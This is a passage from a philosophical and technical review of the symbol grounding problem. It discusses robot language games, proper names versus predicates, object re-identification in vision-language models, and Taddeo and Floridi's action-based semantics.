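Steels and Kaplan compared this teaching with two alternatives. In the first, the robot wandered, and a person named a toy whenever the robot seemed to be looking at it. In the second, a program grouped the 164 views from one teaching session by similarity, without being given any words.

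| How the robot learned | Poo-chi | Ball | Smiley | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games with a teacher | 66% | 92% | 86% | 82% |
| A person naming what it seemed to look at | 40% | 84% | 54% | 59% |
| Grouping without words, one group for each toy | | | | 30% |
| Grouping without words, best word for each group | | | | 47% |

The program found eight groups, and Steels and Kaplan suspect that these reflected lighting and background more than the toys. Even with the best word assigned to each group, the score was not far above the 35% a robot would get by always answering "Smiley". They conclude that language has to influence which categories a robot forms. But their result also supports Taddeo and Floridi's argument. Grouping views by lighting is a mistake only if the aim is to match the teacher's words, and those words drew the robot's attention to toys instead of lamps.

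The experiment did not test the robot on new objects. Every view showed one of the same three toys, so the 82% measures how well the robot recognised those toys in different light and from different sides. A robot that had learned three proper names could have done equally well, and "Smiley" is a proper name in ordinary English. But the robot's design makes it unlikely that the words it learned were proper names. As with Kismet, an exact copy of the ball would have produced the same numbers as the original.

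But there is little reason to think that "ball" meant balls in general. The 256 numbers record how much of each colour a view contains, but not how the colours are arranged. The word therefore probably applied to a red brick that filled as much of the picture as the ball did, and not to a blue ball. Testing it on such a brick and a second ball would have been enough to find out. Adding toys would also have caused trouble, because with about half a dozen objects the comparisons became slow and less accurate.

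### Vogt and the triangle

Paul Vogt was the first to put Steels's language games on mobile robots. In *How mobile robots can self-organise a vocabulary*, the book version of his 2000 thesis, Vogt (2015) recalls that he built the robots from LEGO parts and a homemade control board and spent much of his time repairing them. The robots sensed their surroundings poorly and developed poor vocabularies.

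Vogt also tried a version of the game in which the hearer received no feedback and no sign of what the speaker was attending to, so it had to work out each meaning from what was in view on different occasions. The robots did badly at this, although a later simulation showed that it could work. He now believes that people learn words mainly this way, but that under realistic conditions they also need shared attention or correction.

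His work matters to the grounding debate mostly because of his definition of a symbol, which he took from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A symbol in this sense has three parts: a form, a meaning and a referent. When the speaker said "bami" for the green square, the form was the sound, the meaning was the speaker's category of high greenness, and the referent was the square. In another game, the speaker could use the same form and meaning to refer to a green circle. Because the category links the word to its referent, the word works as a predicate, even though the speaker uses it to pick out one thing.

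By this definition, anything that is a symbol already has a meaning, so Vogt concludes that Harnad's problem is technical and not philosophical. An engineer must build a robot that connects the three parts through its own sensors and movements, and once the robot does so, there is nothing left to explain. Vogt calls this physical symbol grounding and considers it easier than getting a group of robots to share their symbols.

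Taddeo and Floridi reply that the definition assumes what it should explain. A string of 0s and 1s in a robot has a form, a meaning and a referent only for someone who can interpret it, and they note that Peirce thought so too. Whether a robot can be such an interpreter is the question in dispute. They find the same gap in Vogt's answer to critics who said that the meanings were in the designer's head. He wrote that "it will be assumed" that robots which can construct such symbols do so meaningfully. They allow that an engineer might find this assumption useful, but say it cannot be part of a solution. They are right, because a definition can settle what the word "symbol" applies to without showing that a particular robot has any symbols.

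Taddeo and Floridi's objection to the game itself is less convincing. They argue that it only lets robots share meanings they must already have, and they compare it to adding more people to Harnad's group of learners who have only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The comparison would be fair if the robots only exchanged words, but they first play the discrimination game, in which each robot forms categories from what its camera picks up. The dictionary learners cannot do this. The exchange also affects the categories, since robots in Steels's version tend to keep the distinctions that have helped them communicate and lose the others. So Taddeo and Floridi's case depends on their first point, about whether a range on a sensory channel is a meaning for the robot.

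### "Solved"

In his 2008 chapter *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels asks whether an artificial system with a body and sensors can build links between objects, concepts and symbols, and use them to communicate about the world. He answers that it can, and he requires that nobody steer the robots once the experiment has started. Müller objects that Searle asked a different question, whether such a system would understand anything. He sees no sign in Steels's work of how understanding would arise.

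The two sides also mean different things by "grounded". Steels calls a representation grounded when an autonomous process connects it to what the sensors and motors are doing, and a symbol grounded when its representation is grounded. He accepts that a calculator meets this standard trivially, because pressing a key directly sets the internal state for a number. The Talking Heads agents also met it, under much harder conditions. But anyone who shared Harnad's worry would think it still applied to calculators, since people decided what each key stands for. If Steels has solved a problem, it is how robots can get and share working links between words and things.

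Müller would largely agree. He separates the hard problem of how anything physical gives rise to meaning from the easy problem of how to reproduce the role of meaning in behaviour. He connects the hard problem with conscious experience and thinks this kind of robotics does not address it. He lists Steels's work among the existing answers to the easy problem, the only one of the two he considers urgent.

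Müller's sharpest criticism concerns the "communicative success" that the robots adjust their words to achieve. He asks whose success this is. In his view, the programmers chose the aim from outside and found the settings that achieve it. The team's emails from the first week in 1999, which Steels reprints, support his point about the settings. Steels complained that the scenes in Paris were too complicated even for people to play with, and he simplified them. He and a colleague then found that a programming error had broken the feedback, which he thought might explain why the vocabulary had collapsed. After they fixed the error, the agents in Paris quickly began to agree on words.

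But the programmers decided only that a game succeeds when the hearer points to the speaker's topic. They didn't decide what "puxedu" means or when a robot has used it wrongly. When "bami" led the hearer to the red circle, the mistake was a mismatch between the two robots, which they could detect without any human knowing what either meant. The shape networks had no comparable way to detect mistakes. Müller grants that a goal is not yet a meaning. If so, someone can give a robot the goal of being understood without giving it the meaning of any word.

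This reply is limited because a mismatch shows up only if a scene separates the two meanings, so the game cannot settle what a word means beyond the scenes the robots have met. It is also doubtful that failure is bad for the robot. Someone in Harnad's mushroom world who gets a word wrong may fall ill, but a Talking Heads agent only lowers a score. Müller mentions a related criticism by Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues, that such systems have no desires because they have no life to lose.

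The best reason to think the agents have meanings of their own is that nobody gave them their categories. The designers supplied the channels and the rule for splitting them, but they could have chosen both without knowing which words would emerge. The word "puxedu" suggests that they weren't trying to install the English word "green". Taddeo and Floridi would probably still object that the channels are built-in feature detectors, but their condition seems to permit a camera that measures redness, greenness and blueness.

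The experimenters influenced which categories appeared. After 100 games, the two agents that used "gofubo" had no words for width or height, because no scene had required them. Steels then showed them shapes that differed mainly in width, and in game 126 the agents coined "vaviwumu" for the wide one and set the word's boundary themselves.

The channels set a firmer limit. Steels reports some success in letting agents develop new ones, but in the Talking Heads experiment the channels were fixed in advance. The two agents had eight, which measured position, size and colour but not shape. They could describe a triangle as large, green or on the right, but they had no way to call it a triangle, however many triangles Steels put on the board.

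## What a robot needs in order to name one particular object

Steels's agents did without proper names partly because a robot that used them would have to recognise each shape whenever it reappeared. Steels, Loetzsch and Spranger (2016) later took on this problem in *A boy named Sue*, which describes the Grounded Naming Game, where robots have to agree on a name for each individual object. They remark that children need years to develop the knowledge and skills to use proper names, even though nothing seems simpler.

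The "Blackie" objection assumes that a robot that cannot learn general words ends up with names instead. The experiment bears on this assumption because it shows how much machinery a name requires.

### The Grounded Naming Game

Loetzsch's dissertation, *Lexicon Formation in Autonomous Robots*, describes the experiment. Two Sony humanoid robots looked at the same patch of floor from different angles. An experimenter placed two to four objects there at a time, from a set of ten carton boxes, buckets and foam bricks, and moved, turned or swapped them between scenes. Playing thousands of games on the robots would have taken too long, so Loetzsch recorded what each robot perceived in 215 scenes. Ten software agents then played 25,000 games with the recordings. In each game, one agent had the first robot's view and another had the second's. Otherwise, the games worked like the guessing game.

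In earlier simulated versions, each object came with a ready-made label such as "obj-1" that identified it to the agents. With real cameras, each agent had to identify the objects from its camera images.

The vision software treats any new region that stands out from the background as an object, without using a list of expected things. A tracker then follows each object from image to image, assuming that objects do not jump across the scene or change colour at random. For every object, the software calculates seven features on a scale from 0 to 1: two for position, two for colour, and one each for width, height and brightness.

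Each agent stores typical combinations of these features, which Loetzsch calls prototypical views. The distance between an object e and a stored view v is the average difference between their features:

d(e, v) = (1/7) Σ |eᵢ − vᵢ|

The agent matches an object to the nearest view. If two objects in the same scene have the same nearest view, they cannot be the same object, so the agent creates a new view for the one that fits less well. An agent that never saw an orange cube and a red cube together would therefore probably take them for a single cube that varied in colour.

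The agent at first gives each new view its own "individual", an internal marker meant to stand for one thing in the world. It attaches names to these individuals and scores the names much as agents in the guessing game score their words.

So far an agent has no way to tell that two views show the same object. A red block standing up can look more like a standing orange block than like itself lying down. Loetzsch therefore added a step that uses the tracker. Suppose an agent matches a red bar to one view, the experimenter changes the bar's position, and the agent then matches it to another view. If the tracker has followed the bar throughout, the agent merges the two individuals into one, which keeps both views and both names. Which name survives depends on later games. To avoid hasty mergers, the agent merges two individuals only when both have already proved reliable in successful games.

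Loetzsch also tried a different rule, by which an agent merged two individuals if the same name had become firmly attached to both.

| Grounds for merging two individuals | Individuals per agent, for ten objects | Successful games |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 17 | over 95% |
| Both have the same name | about 15 | over 95% |
| The tracker followed one object from view to view | about 11 | about 90% |

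Without the tracking step, the agents communicate slightly better. A hearer only has to find the right object, and separate words for the standing bar and the lying bar are enough for that. But the agents no longer treat the two as the same bar, and Loetzsch concludes that their words then name views of objects, not the objects themselves. So success in the game is poor evidence that a robot has proper names.

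He attributes the lower success rate with tracking mainly to timing, because an agent that has merged two views uses one name while others still use two. Agents also sometimes merge views of different objects, which lowers the count of individuals as much as a correct merger does. The figure of 11 individuals therefore does not show that the agents had nearly one for each object.

The robots invented the names, and nobody told them which views showed the same object. The designers supplied the assumption that an object moves continuously, but this applies to any object the robots might meet, so it seems to be a capacity rather than a built-in meaning.

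### A repainted toy and its copy

Using a name requires re-identification, which means deciding whether something in view is the same individual as something seen before. The robot has to recognize an object across views that look different and distinguish it from lookalikes. Loetzsch's tracking step addresses only the first task.

Suppose one of his agents has a name for toy 1, the green ball, and someone slowly paints the ball red while the robot watches. The tracker updates its record of an object's colour with each image, so it might keep tracking the ball, though a sudden change of colour would probably make it register a new object. If it does keep tracking the ball, the agent can link the red view to the same individual and go on using the name, so it would pass the changed-object test. Loetzsch compares this to watching somebody paint a red car green.

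Suppose someone brings in an exact copy of the ball as it was before the painting. The agent would give the copy the same name, because it chooses a name by finding the nearest stored view, and the green view is still linked to that name. It would also use the name for any red ball of that size, because it has linked the red view too, so tracking has made the name apply to more things. The rules Loetzsch describes would not stop the agent from using the name for both balls while they lay side by side, since they match different views.

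Loetzsch did not run this test. The objects in the naming experiment looked different enough for the robots to tell them apart. He had also recorded 168 scenes that could contain two objects of the same kind, such as identical foam bricks, but he kept these for experiments on other kinds of words. *The grounded naming game*, another account of this research, describes the resulting words as "grounded proper names". By the duplicate test, however, they are predicates, each true of anything that resembles one of several views. The difference doesn't show when there are no duplicates, because a predicate true of only one object picks it out as well as a name would.

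| What the robot goes by | Toy 1 after repainting in view | Copy of the original toy |
|---|---|---|
| One stored view | no | yes |
| Several views linked by tracking | yes | yes |
| The toy's path since the robot learned the name | yes | no |

Only the last row has the answers that a proper name requires. But when the robot looks away, it loses the toy's path and needs other evidence, such as a scratch on the toy or a record of where the toy was.

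### Following one cup among three

The shell game tests whether a viewer can keep track of one object among identical ones. Someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and then moves the cups around. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, gave it to vision-language models, which take images or video along with text and reply in text. They made 100 short videos, each with three identical cups or cards and five swaps. Every existing model they tested scored close to 33%, the score expected from guessing. When there were no swaps, most models were nearly perfect.

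Models seemed to do better on an older set of videos, where Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on cup games. But some of those videos had distinctive or transparent cups, and in others nobody moved the cups. When Liu and Lee kept only videos with three identical opaque cups and at least one swap, the score fell to 31%. The model had apparently been finding the right cup by its appearance, which requires only a predicate.

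They also give a mathematical reason why following is harder than recognising. Each swap rearranges the objects, so the final arrangement is the product of all the rearrangements in order:

π = π_T ∘ … ∘ π₂ ∘ π₁

If the cups look identical, missing one swap can make the answer wrong. If each cup has its own mark, the swaps don't matter, because comparing the first and last frames is enough. Liu and Lee prove that tracking five or more identical objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, while finding a marked object is in a much easier class, AC⁰. If a widely held conjecture is true, a transformer (the usual design for these models) with a fixed number of layers cannot solve the harder problem for videos of every length unless it writes out intermediate steps. The proof doesn't explain why the models failed with only three cups and five swaps, but it does show that re-identification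 can be harder than recognition in principle, not just for lack of training.

When Liu and Lee trained an open model, Molmo2, to write out the object's path before answering, it scored over 90%. Newer systems have also overcome the problem. According to *Ask About the Right Moment* (2026), GPT-6.1 answered all 56 videos in an unreleased set of card games. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) describes a recurrent model, which carries information forward from one step to the next. After training on games of up to 30 swaps, it could handle games of 50. Smaller models can still fail. In *Temporal Self-Distillation* (2026), an open model with eight billion parameters scored 31%, and 33% after extra training meant to help it keep track of changes in videos.

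### "My cup"

Vision-language models begin with thousands of general words and no names for their users' belongings. *ReCoG* (2026) notes that they recognise a dog as a dog but not as the user's own. Taddeo and Floridi predicted the reverse for Kismet.

Cohen, Gal and colleagues (2022), in *This is my unicorn, Fluffy*, tried to add such names to CLIP, a network that scores how well a sentence matches an image. CLIP represents each word it reads as a list of numbers. Cohen and colleagues left the network unchanged and looked for a new list to stand for, say, one user's skirt. They first trained a separate network to turn images into word-like lists, using ordinary captioned pictures. Given a few photos of the skirt, this network produces a first guess, which the system then adjusts to reduce

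L = −log [ e^cos(p, s) / (e^cos(p, s) + 2e^cos(t, s)) ]

p is the average of CLIP's representations of the photos, s represents a sentence containing the new word, t represents the general word "skirt", and cos measures similarity. L falls as the sentence becomes more like the photos and less like skirts in general. The method therefore needs the general word to learn a name for one particular skirt.

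To test the new words, Cohen and colleagues had CLIP search for photos from descriptions such as "White cabinets are behind the [skirt]", with the new word in brackets. They scored each search as 1 divided by the rank of the right photo, so a system that always put it second would average 50%.

| Search method | Clothes | Objects and animals in videos |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 2.9% | 2.8% |
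| Description with the general word | 17.6% | 37.6% |
| The same, averaged with the user's photos | 18.8% | 47.2% |
| Description with the new word | 28.4% | 61.2% |

The new words clearly helped. The higher scores on the videos are weaker evidence of re-identification, because the example pictures came from earlier frames of the same videos. The system learns each word only from how the object looks, so the word should apply equally well to an identical skirt that belongs to someone else.

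General training may even make it harder for a model to name particular objects. In *IIR-VLM*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) found that leading vision-language models often failed to pick out the same person, pet or object from a few similar pictures. They attribute this to the part of the model that processes images, which is good at general content but has not been trained to tell similar individuals apart. To address this, they added specialist networks with that training, such as one for recognising faces.

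A robot also has to keep track of the right object while it acts. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2025) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. These models tend to treat "my cup" as "a cup". The paper's method changes the model's input without altering the model itself.

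1. The user supplies about five photos of the cup.
2. When the user asks for "my cup", a detector finds every cup in view.
3. Each photo votes for the cup it most resembles, and the software selects the cup with the most votes.
4. The software tints that cup red in the camera images and follows it from frame to frame. It also changes "my cup" in the instruction to "the red cup".

Lee and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with eight kinds of object, including cups, slippers and plush toys. In each trial, the user's object stood beside two lookalikes of the same kind. The arm had to either point to the user's object or put it somewhere, such as in a bowl. For comparison, they tried adding to the instruction either a written description or a learned word of the kind Cohen and colleagues used.

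| What the model received | Pointing to the object | Picking it up and placing it |
|---|---|---|
| The original instruction | 30.0% | 18.8% |
| A description or a learned word | 40.0–45.0% | 27.5–31.2% |
| The tint and the new instruction | 80.0% | 58.8% |

With three objects to choose from, 30% is about what guessing would give. The failure of the learned word is the most informative. The model that the word came from could detect whether the user's object was in a still picture with more than 95% accuracy. But when the robot moved, its attention often drifted to a lookalike, and even when it stayed on the right object, the arm sometimes reached for the wrong one.

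In the successful method, the software replaces "my cup" in the instruction with a predicate, "red cup", and tints the picture so that the predicate is true of only one cup. The part of the system that controls the arm therefore doesn't need to process a name. Both changes are necessary. In simulated tests with one type of robot, the success rate was 83.5% with both, 5.2% with the tint alone and 18.8% with the new instruction alone.

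The software outside the control model still has to keep track of the cup, and it sometimes failed to do so. About half of the real robot's failures occurred because its three cameras were tracking different objects. In one simulation, the tracker found the right object again 95.5% of the time when the object had been out of sight for four seconds, but only 65.5% when it had been out of sight for eight.

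The lookalikes in these trials differed in their details, so the trials did not include the duplicate test. The photos would match an exact copy just as well as the user's cup. If someone painted the cup while the robot was switched off, the photos might no longer match it. Even continuous tracking may fail during such a change. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* that existing trackers often lose an object when its appearance changes greatly, as when someone cuts up an apple, and they built a system to recover it.

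Robots can instead tell copies apart by location. *MaskHarness-WAM* (2026) distinguishes identical objects with descriptions like "the third object from the left", but such a description picks out a different object once someone rearranges the row. *GazeSplat* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a name. The user looks at an object and says something like "bring me this one", and the system links the words to one object in a three-dimensional map. The link persists while a four-legged robot with an arm travels to the object and picks it up. Among similar objects without identifying marks, the system chose the right one in 85.2% of 330 trials with the user standing still and 98.2% of 57 trials with the user walking. The robot completed 36 of 38 tasks. Such a map can distinguish a toy from its copy as long as neither is moved. If someone swapped them while the robot was elsewhere,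 it would presumably bring the wrong one, as would a person who hadn't seen the swap.

These systems don't prove that names are always harder to learn than predicates, because the models were trained on many cups but never on this user's cup, and some of their difficulty with "my cup" comes from that lack of exposure. The shell game is better evidence, because exposure to cups doesn't help anyone follow one cup among several that look the same.

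### A label for one appearance

Taddeo and Floridi could reply that they objected only that Kismet's word would not extend to other green things, which doesn't require Kismet to have a name in this full sense. A label tied to one stored view of a toy has that defect, and in that respect it is like a name. But by the duplicate and changed-object tests, it is a very narrow predicate, not a name.

The distinction affects what the trainer should do next. If the robot's word is too narrow a predicate, she can show the robot a green toy of another shape, and a suitable learning rule can then give less weight to shape. If the word is a name, hearing it with a second toy may only teach the robot that two toys share a name, as two dogs may both be called Blackie.

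## Taddeo and Floridi's own solution: meanings from the robot's actions

Training the robot on a second green toy would not have satisfied Taddeo and Floridi, because the trainer would still have supplied the word. They ended their 2005 review with a dilemma that they thought faced any attempt to solve the symbol grounding problem. If a theory assumes that a robot can form general representations, it takes for granted part of what it has to explain, but if it gives up representations, the robot is left without even the simplest general category.

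They concluded that a solution would have to combine at least seven features:

1. The agent builds its symbols up from sensing and movement.
2. Feedback also runs downwards, to keep the symbols in step with the agent's dealings with its environment.
3. The agent has some ability to form representations.
4. It has some ability to form categories or abstractions.
5. It can communicate with other agents, so that its symbols gain their grounding over time and do not make up a "private language".
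6. All these abilities develop through evolution.
7. Nothing in the process breaks the Z condition, which forbids built-in and imported meanings.

The worry about a private language comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein. He argued that if only one speaker could ever understand a language, there would be no difference between using its words correctly and only seeming to.

In 2005 Taddeo and Floridi left open whether anything could have all seven features. In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), they argued that a robot could if it took its first meanings from its own actions. ("Praxical" is their word for interactions with the environment through which an agent learns about it.) Two of the proposals they had rejected also tied meaning to a robot's actions, and their reasons for rejecting those proposals bear on their own.

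### Predictions and rewards

In *Concepts from Time Series*, Rosenstein and Cohen (1998) described how an agent could extract categories from its stream of sensor readings. They simulated a game of pursuit and avoidance between two players, each following a fixed strategy. The simulator recorded the distance between the players, and a program grouped the recordings by similarity, without any labels. In the version that Taddeo and Floridi reviewed, 100 encounters produced six groups, each with a prototype, or typical pattern. Taddeo and Floridi give "chase", "contact" and "escape" as examples. Each category's meaning was what it let the agent predict, such as whether the players were about to meet.

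The next step was a real robot. For *Continuous Categories For a Mobile Robot* (Rosenstein and Cohen, 1999), a wheeled Pioneer 1 repeatedly approached objects, touched them and backed away. Whenever a sensor reading changed suddenly, the software saved five seconds of readings from around that moment. It measured the difference between two series of readings X and Y from the same sensor as

d(X, Y) = Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

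In an invented example, a robot approaches an obstacle twice. Its distance from the obstacle in metres is 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 the first time, and 2.0, 1.6 and 1.1 the second. The squared differences between the two approaches add up to 0.02. If the robot then backs away and records 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0, the squared differences from the first approach add up to 5. The two approaches therefore go into one group and the retreat into another.

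The robot encountered each of six objects at least five times. All of them carried the same red mark for the camera to find, so the software had to sort them by what happened during contact. It tended to group encounters with the same object together. In one analysis, it also put the objects that the robot could grasp in a larger group, separate from the wall. Encounters with a small ball and a small cup looked similar until the ball rolled out of the gripper, about 1.8 seconds after the first sudden change.

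The robot labelled its categories with arbitrary symbols. Rosenstein and Cohen argued that these got their meaning from the predictions the robot could make with them. For instance, if its latest readings matched the start of the wall pattern, it could predict that its bump switch would soon go off. They reported no trial with an unfamiliar object, but such a symbol should apply to any wall that produces a similar collision.

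Taddeo and Floridi objected that such an agent must plot its readings on a graph of distance against time, and that the programmer supplies the coordinate system and the conventions for using it. They seem to mistake an illustration for the mechanism. The formula compares two lists of numbers in the order the sensor produced them, so the robot never has to interpret a graph. The Z condition also allows the robot to have a clock and a distance sensor. Taddeo and Floridi could have made a better case against the templates that told the robot which sudden changes to look for, or against the number of typical patterns it kept for each sensor, because the designers chose both in advance.

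Ron Sun gave the agent's goals a larger role. In *Papers available*, a message announcing his work, Sun (2000) wrote that symbols must be grounded in the interaction between agent and world as well as in lower-level processing. As Taddeo and Floridi describe his theory, a representation of an object captures what the agent can use the object for. The agent first learns what works by trial and error, and later turns its successes into explicit rules.

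Sun's system CLARION does the trial-and-error part with Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action a is in each situation s, and updates the estimate after every attempt:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

α sets the speed of learning, r is the reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Taddeo and Floridi objected to r, because the programmer sets it.

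Sun had suggested that agents might evolve their goals instead. In the kind of artificial evolution he cited, a formula scores the fitness of each agent, and the highest-scoring agents pass on their features. Taddeo and Floridi replied that the programmer writes the formula and chooses the environment, so the agents' goals would still be hers.

### A robot with two machines

Taddeo and Floridi call their theory action-based semantics. In this theory, the meaning of a symbol is initially an internal state that the agent enters when it acts. They explain this with an imagined robot, FOTOC, that moves around a laboratory and has a light sensor on each side.

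FOTOC consists of two machines. Machine 1 senses the laboratory and moves the robot. Each interaction e with the surroundings puts it in an internal state

S = f(e)

and similar interactions produce the same state. Machine 2 has no direct contact with the laboratory. It receives the state of machine 1, registers it less finely, and attaches a symbol from a stock of arbitrary ones. The symbol is therefore g(S), or g(f(e)).

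Each machine has what Floridi calls a level of abstraction, the set of variables it works with and the values they can take. How finely the machine registers things depends on this level. A machine whose only values are "left", "right" and "straight on" has a coarser level than one that records degrees. FOTOC's hardware fixes the levels of both its machines. The table follows Taddeo and Floridi's example, with invented symbols.

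| What FOTOC does | State of machine 1 | What machine 2 registers | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left by 15° | left | change of direction | "zib" |
| Turns left by 30° | left | change of direction | "zib" |
| Turns right | right | change of direction | "zib" |
| Keeps going straight | straight on | no change | "mok" |

The two left turns merge in machine 1, and left and right turns merge in machine 2. FOTOC ends up with one symbol for turning and none for turning left.

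Machine 2 follows two rules. Under the storing rule, it records each symbol in its memory with the state it goes with. Under the performing rule, it first searches its memory for a state it cannot distinguish from the new one. If it finds one, it reuses that state's symbol. Otherwise it takes a new symbol from the stock, where each symbol can be taken only once. So if FOTOC's first turn gets "zib", every later turn does too.

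Taddeo and Floridi argue that this meets the Z condition because the internal state arises automatically when the robot acts. Nobody selects or rewards it, and the purpose of the action makes no difference. If FOTOC turns left to avoid a chair, the symbol is linked to the turn, not to avoiding the chair. They contrast this with Wittgenstein's example of a builder who calls "slab" to get his assistant to bring one. Unlike FOTOC's symbols, which require no partner or purpose, the builder's word depends on a practice he shares with his assistant and on what he wants.

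Their argument is weakest where machine 2 merges states. Something has to make it group right turns with left turns rather than, say, with going straight. They answer that the robot's structure determines this, and that evolution could have produced the structure. They compare the robot to a plant that turns towards blue light. An observer may describe the plant as abstracting blue from the rest of the light, as long as nobody takes the description literally.

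But a feature detector in a neural network is also part of a system's structure, and in 2005 Taddeo and Floridi counted built-in feature detectors as a breach. If FOTOC's levels of abstraction are harmless, the detectors should be too. The levels may even be worse, because an engineer who builds machine 2 so that it does not distinguish one turn from another has fixed the extension of "zib" in advance, much as the maker of the light meter fixed the extension of "green".

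### Is "zib" a predicate?

"Zib" is a general word by the logician's definition. Its extension is the set of all interactions e for which g(f(e)) = "zib". This includes turns that FOTOC has never made, such as 22° to the left, so the symbol passes the new-object test with actions in place of objects. Taddeo and Floridi similarly conclude that FOTOC's symbols can name whole classes, and that the theory therefore avoids the limitation they had found in Kismet.

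This makes it hard for Taddeo and Floridi to maintain that Kismet could have learned only a name. Kismet's "griyn" concept responds in the same way to any two toys that its releasers do not distinguish, just as machine 2 responds in the same way to any two turns. If failing to register a difference is enough to make FOTOC's symbol general, it should be enough to make Kismet's general too.

Machine 2 also differs from people who use general words. Someone can see that a lime and a spinach leaf are different colours and still call both green. In Harnad's terms, this person discriminates between the two and identifies them as the same kind of thing, whereas machine 2 identifies turns but cannot discriminate between them. In the shape networks, learning to sort the images brought those of the same shape closer together but did not make them identical. FOTOC as a whole does slightly better than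 machine 2, since machine 1 has different states for left and right, but this difference never reaches the part of the robot that has the symbols.

"Zib" can be a predicate despite the lack of discrimination, because a word's extension depends only on what the word is true of. But the design severely restricts the vocabulary. Since g(f(e)) has a single value, each interaction gets exactly one symbol, and no two symbols can ever apply to the same thing. "Green", "round" and "toy" all apply to the trainer's green ball, so a single machine 2 of this design could have at most one of them. By contrast, Steels's agents could describe the same shape as green, small or on the left, because they divided each sensory channel separately.

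### From turning to "green"

FOTOC's first symbols name its own actions, but "green" applies to things outside the robot. Taddeo and Floridi offer two ways to get from symbols for actions to words like "green".

One is through the sensors. Taddeo and Floridi count sensing as a kind of interaction, so machine 1 enters one state in any dark place and another in any light place, and machine 2 can attach a symbol to each state. With a colour sensor, FOTOC could get a symbol for green places in the same way. But such a robot would be little more than the engineer's light meter with a memory, because the sensor would already have separated green from everything else.

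Using the sensors also weakens the argument for starting with actions. Taddeo and Floridi write that forming representations from perceptual data "cannot but breach the Z condition". They would need to explain why FOTOC's state for dark places is acceptable when Harnad's categories, which also come from camera data, are not.

The other way is to classify things by how the agent responds to them. In a scenario later in the paper, agents open their mouths to feed and hide when a predator attacks. A symbol linked to hiding could come to apply to everything the agent hides from. This might work for words like "food" and "danger", but it works poorly for "green". An animal may eat a green leaf, ignore a green stone and run away from a green snake. It has no response that it gives to all green things and only to green things, unless a trainer rewards it for one.

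This solution has difficulty even with words for kinds of object. Taddeo and Floridi say that for an agent like FOTOC, the meaning of "slab" would be the internal state that the corresponding action triggers, but they do not say which action this is. Builders lift, carry and lay both slabs and beams, so none of these actions would distinguish the two words. An agent that hides from all predators and nothing else also could not distinguish a word for predators from an instruction to hide.

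### Who rewards the right symbols?

The performing rule makes FOTOC consistent, so Taddeo and Floridi need to explain how an agent could acquire the rule without help. They imagine a first generation with a simpler design, in which machine 2 may give one state several symbols or use one symbol for several states. Hebbian learning then strengthens the links the agent uses most. Billard and Dautenhahn's robots also used it, to link words to sensor readings. If machine 2 happens to have used "zib" for turning six times and "mok" twice, it becomes more likely to use "zib" again, and repeated use eventually makes that link stable.

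Frequency alone would make the agent consistent without making "zib" any better than "mok". But Taddeo and Floridi also include a reinforcement signal that depends on how efficient a link is in the environment, and they write of agents obtaining the "right" links (their quotation marks). They acknowledge that a critic could call this a bias from outside, which they had objected to in CLARION. They answer with an evolutionary method called local selection.

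In this method, every agent has a store of energy. Actions use energy, and some also bring in more from the surroundings. An agent dies when its energy runs out and reproduces when its store passes a certain level. As Menczer, Degeratu and Street explain in *Efficient and Scalable Pareto Optimization by Evolutionary Local Selection Algorithms* (2000), the program compares each agent with a fixed threshold rather than with other agents. Agents affect one another by using up the same limited resources. This keeps the population varied, which Taddeo and Floridi welcome because different groups could then develop different meanings.

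Taddeo and Floridi propose that in some parts of the environment "the energy resources are set according to some instantiation of Hebb's rule". Agents that follow the rule would do well there and have more offspring. Taddeo and Floridi conclude that no programmer has intervened, since the agents only adapt to a bias already in their surroundings.

Local selection differs from the method Taddeo and Floridi rejected when they discussed Sun. A fitness formula requires the programmer to specify which behaviour scores well, whereas with local selection she could provide only food and predators, and agents with stable symbols might do better because they found more food. That would be a reasonable answer to the objection. But in Taddeo and Floridi's scenario, the environment gives agents energy for following Hebb's rule itself, which is the behaviour the scenario is meant to explain. In a simulation,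 a programmer would have to arrange this. Taddeo and Floridi objected that Sun's approach relied on "the programmer's purposeful choice of an environment" as well as on a formula, and the objection about the environment also applies to their own approach.

Taddeo and Floridi could reply that nature might contain such places without anybody arranging it, and that they need to show only that their scenario is possible. They do say they are not trying to show that it is biologically plausible. But if a possible story is enough for them, they should accept one from Sun too. When he suggested that an agent's basic goals could arise from its dealings with the world, they demanded a "logically valid and empirically plausible answer" about how this would happen.

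Menczer and colleagues tested the algorithm on a graph search and two optimisation problems with competing objectives, not on agents with symbols, so their work does not provide the missing evidence. They also note that local selection puts minimal pressure on a population. Local selection may therefore be a slow way to spread stable symbols.

### Recovering left and right

Taddeo and Floridi recognise that merging states makes FOTOC's vocabulary poorer, and that "turning" might itself be merged into "moving". They think a population can make up for this through communication. They imagine three kinds of predator, a, b and c, and two groups of agents, one that forms only general meanings and one that forms only specific ones. The agents play a version of the guessing game that Steels's robots played.

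Suppose, again with invented words, that a general agent says "vok" when any predator attacks, while a specific agent has a separate word for each predator ("ta", "te" and "ti"). When predator a attacks, the general agent says "vok". The specific agent hides, survives, and stores "vok" with its current state, alongside its own word "ta". It now has two words for the same state, so communication lets an agent have more than one symbol for each interaction.

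| Agent | Attack by a | Attack by b | Attack by c |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent at first | vok | vok | vok |
| Specific agent at first | ta | te | ti |
| Specific agent after hearing "vok" during an attack by a | ta, vok | te | ti |
| General agent after hearing "ta" during an attack by a | vok, ta | vok, ta | vok, ta |

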